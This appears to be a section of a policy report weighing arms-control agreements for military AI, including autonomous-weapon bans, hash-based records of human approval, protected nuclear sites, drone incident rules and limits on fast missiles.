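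TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even Bessent's version would allow a general to order a thousand drones into battle and let them choose every target, because a human would have been involved in launching the operation.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The full text of the declaration, published in Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), does not mention AI. But the talks could cover AI in conventional forces, and they would include the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals.

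Vague promises may be a necessary first stage, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments now need agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. At least four kinds of agreement could do this for conventional military AI, or reduce the harm if it fails.

### Banning autonomous weapons

A ban on autonomous weapons would mainly reduce the risk that two swarms start fighting before any commander can stop them. It would also prevent a drone from attacking a nuclear base when its owner can no longer recall it. But it would do little about a disarming strike, because AI could find every launcher while a person approved each attack. It would not have stopped Operation Spider's Web either, because people piloted most of the drones.

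The hardest part of a ban on autonomous weapons would be checking compliance, because inspectors can't see a drone's software settings. An army could obey the ban for years and then make its drones autonomous with an update on the first day of a war. Each side would know that the other could do this, so each would have a reason to keep an update ready.

The United States, Russia and Israel would object to a ban, and the consensus rule lets each of them block it in Geneva. Supporters could negotiate a stricter treaty elsewhere, as governments did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined those treaties. If they stayed out of this one too, it might protect civilians in many wars without affecting the forces most likely to start a nuclear war. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026)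 urged states to adopt a one-year mandate within the existing convention instead.

A total ban on autonomous weapons would also cover the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, and few navies would accept it without an exception for them. The exception would have to depend on something visible, such as whether the gun is fixed to a ship, because an exception for "defensive" weapons would let each country decide which of its own weapons qualified.

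### Proving that a person decided

Altmann and Sauer think states could show that they were obeying a ban without revealing their software. Each state would keep secure records of how its operators controlled their weapons, and an international body could ask to see the records of particular attacks afterwards. Altmann had worked out a detailed version with the physicist Mark Gubrud in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). It would work roughly as follows:

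1. When an operator approves an attack, the control system records what the operator saw, who the operator was, and what order they gave and when.
2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. If anyone changes even one pixel of the record, the hash comes out completely different, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. The state sends the hash to the international body but keeps the record itself secret.
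4. If another country complains about an attack, the body asks for that one record and calculates its hash. If the two hashes match, the state has not altered the record since it sent the first one.

The body could also check a random sample of attacks. Suppose 5 percent of a country's attacks had no human approval, and the country could not produce convincing records for them. A check of 20 attacks would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a check of 60 would have a 95 percent chance. But the body would need a full list of attacks to sample from, and a cheating country would leave some off.

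The hash proves only that nobody changed the record after the state sent the hash. A state that had a week to send the hash could let a drone attack by itself, then put an officer in front of the recorded images and film the officer pressing a button. A deadline of a few minutes would make this much harder. But jamming might delay an honest report, and an enemy spy could count the hashes to learn how many attacks were under way. The state could hide the number by sending one combined hash at fixed intervals, whether or not any attacks had taken place.

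If an officer approves a target every five seconds, each attack will have a genuine record of approval, but the officer may have had little real control. Inspectors would have to check how long the officer spent on each decision and what information was on the screen, and the treaty would have to specify how much time and information is enough.

The records might help in a crisis, although Altmann and Sauer designed them for checking a treaty. Suppose a drone hits an early-warning radar and its owner says it was an accident. A record showing that an operator had approved a fuel truck 40 km away as the target would be fairly good evidence of a mistake, provided its hash was sent before the drone hit the radar. A missing record would not prove that nobody ordered the attack, because a government that had ordered it could have turned the recorder off. To help, a record would have to reach the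 other side quickly, and that side's leaders would have to trust the body that checked it.

Russia and the United States would probably object to the records as well as the ban, since the September text no longer even mentions traceability. Armed forces would worry that a record might reveal what their sensors can detect. The international body could reduce this problem by letting its inspectors view the record in the owner's country without taking a copy.

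### Keeping autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces

A narrower agreement would forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear forces and the systems that command them. It would address the risk of a conventional attack that looks like the start of a nuclear one, and would let armies keep autonomous weapons for ordinary battles.

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them. Nuclear rivals could exchange lists of early-warning radars, missile silos and command bunkers in the same way. Satellites have already revealed many of these sites, so a list would give away fairly little.

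A list of off-limits locations can't protect mobile launchers or submarines, because they depend on hiding. A state could instead declare a large area in which its nuclear launchers patrol, and its rival could promise to keep autonomous weapons out. But the state might then move conventional launchers into the same area, and the rival would have to leave them alone or break its promise. The rival would therefore want a promise that only nuclear forces use the area, but inspectors could check this only by learning where the launchers are.

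Protected areas would also take up far more of some countries than others. Suppose a country lists 20 sites, and its rival must keep autonomous weapons at least 50 km from each. If the circles do not overlap, they cover

20 × π × 50² ≈ 157,000 square kilometres.

That is less than 1 percent of Russia but about a fifth of Pakistan. Indian commanders would be much more reluctant than Ukrainian commanders to accept such a rule, unless the distance were smaller.

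Satellites could usually show that someone had attacked a listed site, but not whether a person had approved the attack. A ban on all attacks against listed sites would therefore be much easier to check than a ban on autonomous ones. It would also be much harder to negotiate, because the United States plans to attack enemy launchers in a nuclear war, and Ukraine would refuse to spare the bases from which Russian bombers attack its cities. A compromise might cover radars and satellites that warn of nuclear attack, but not bombers.

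The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar rule in their 1972 arms treaties, which forbade each side to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Both sides benefited because each would otherwise have had to guess how many missiles the other had. Early-warning systems also benefit both sides in peacetime, since neither gains if the other fears an attack and can't tell whether one is coming. In a war, though, an attacker may gain a lot by disabling the other side's early-warning systems.

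### An agreement on incidents

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other and sometimes collided. The two navies agreed in 1972 on rules for such encounters. Ships must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and must use agreed signals to show their next move. The navies also promised to meet every year to discuss incidents. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could have or what they could carry.

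In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It would address accidental clashes in peacetime or early in a crisis, before either side has decided to fight. Such encounters already happen with uncrewed vehicles. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later, and in 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea.

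One of the simplest rules would be a minimum distance between opposing drone swarms. Suppose two swarms fly towards each other at 120 km/h each, so the gap closes by 4 km a minute. If a supervisor needs five minutes to step in, the swarms should turn back while they are still at least 20 km apart. Faster drones would need more room. Each side could measure the distance with its own radar, so nobody would have to inspect any software.

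The rules could also require drones to stay well away from crewed ships, or to broadcast a signal when they have no human operator. The second rule would be harder to enforce because a drone could send a false signal, and a commander may want to hide which drones have lost contact.

Underwater drones are the biggest gap. The 1972 agreement did little about submerged submarines, and American and Russian ones collided in 1992 and 1993. A navy that sends a drone to follow a missile submarine will not announce the drone's position. It might accept a rule against following such submarines too closely, but to prove a violation, the submarine's owner would have to reveal that it had detected the drone, and perhaps where the submarine was.

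China would be the hardest partner to persuade. Chinese officials have long complained that safety rules would make it easier for American forces to operate near China's coast. But some progress is possible. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), citing a White House fact sheet, reports that Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents at their September 2026 meeting. China's foreign ministry said the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The memorandum could include rules for drones, but the Chinese statement gave few details.

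A crisis hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreement could require each side to reply within a set time, and both could make routine calls to check that the other responds.

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would be a good model for limiting the nuclear danger. Each country promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. China and the United States have no equivalent. A similar agreement would require a government whose radar failed during a drone battle to ask about the failure before assuming it was facing a nuclear attack, although in a severe crisis it might not believe the reply.

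### Limits on fast missiles

Finally, rivals could limit missiles that arrive quickly, such as hypersonic weapons based near a border. This would not restrict AI, but it would give a frightened government longer to check an alarm. A missile travelling at 2 km per second covers 1,000 km in a little over eight minutes, so moving its launcher 1,000 km farther back gives the other side about eight more minutes to decide.

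Such limits are comparatively easy to check because they concern large objects that countries must build, test and store. The 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 covered all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases to confirm it. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. Ships and aircraft can also carry fast missiles, so a new agreement that covered only land-based ones would leave a large loophole.

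China would object strongly to limits on land-based missiles, because it relies on them to keep American ships away from Taiwan. In 2017 the head of US forces in the Pacific estimated that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would have violated the 1987 treaty if China had been a member. Russia would have to give up missiles it has used in Ukraine, and the United States would have to abandon new weapons it wants partly to catch up.

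A country that gave up fast missiles might also buy more long-range drones, which are slower but could still arrive with little warning. A drone flying at 200 km/h takes five hours to travel 1,000 km, but at a height of 100 metres it stays below a ground radar's horizon until it is about 36 km away. Without aircraft or other sensors to spot it earlier, the defenders would have about 11 minutes of warning.
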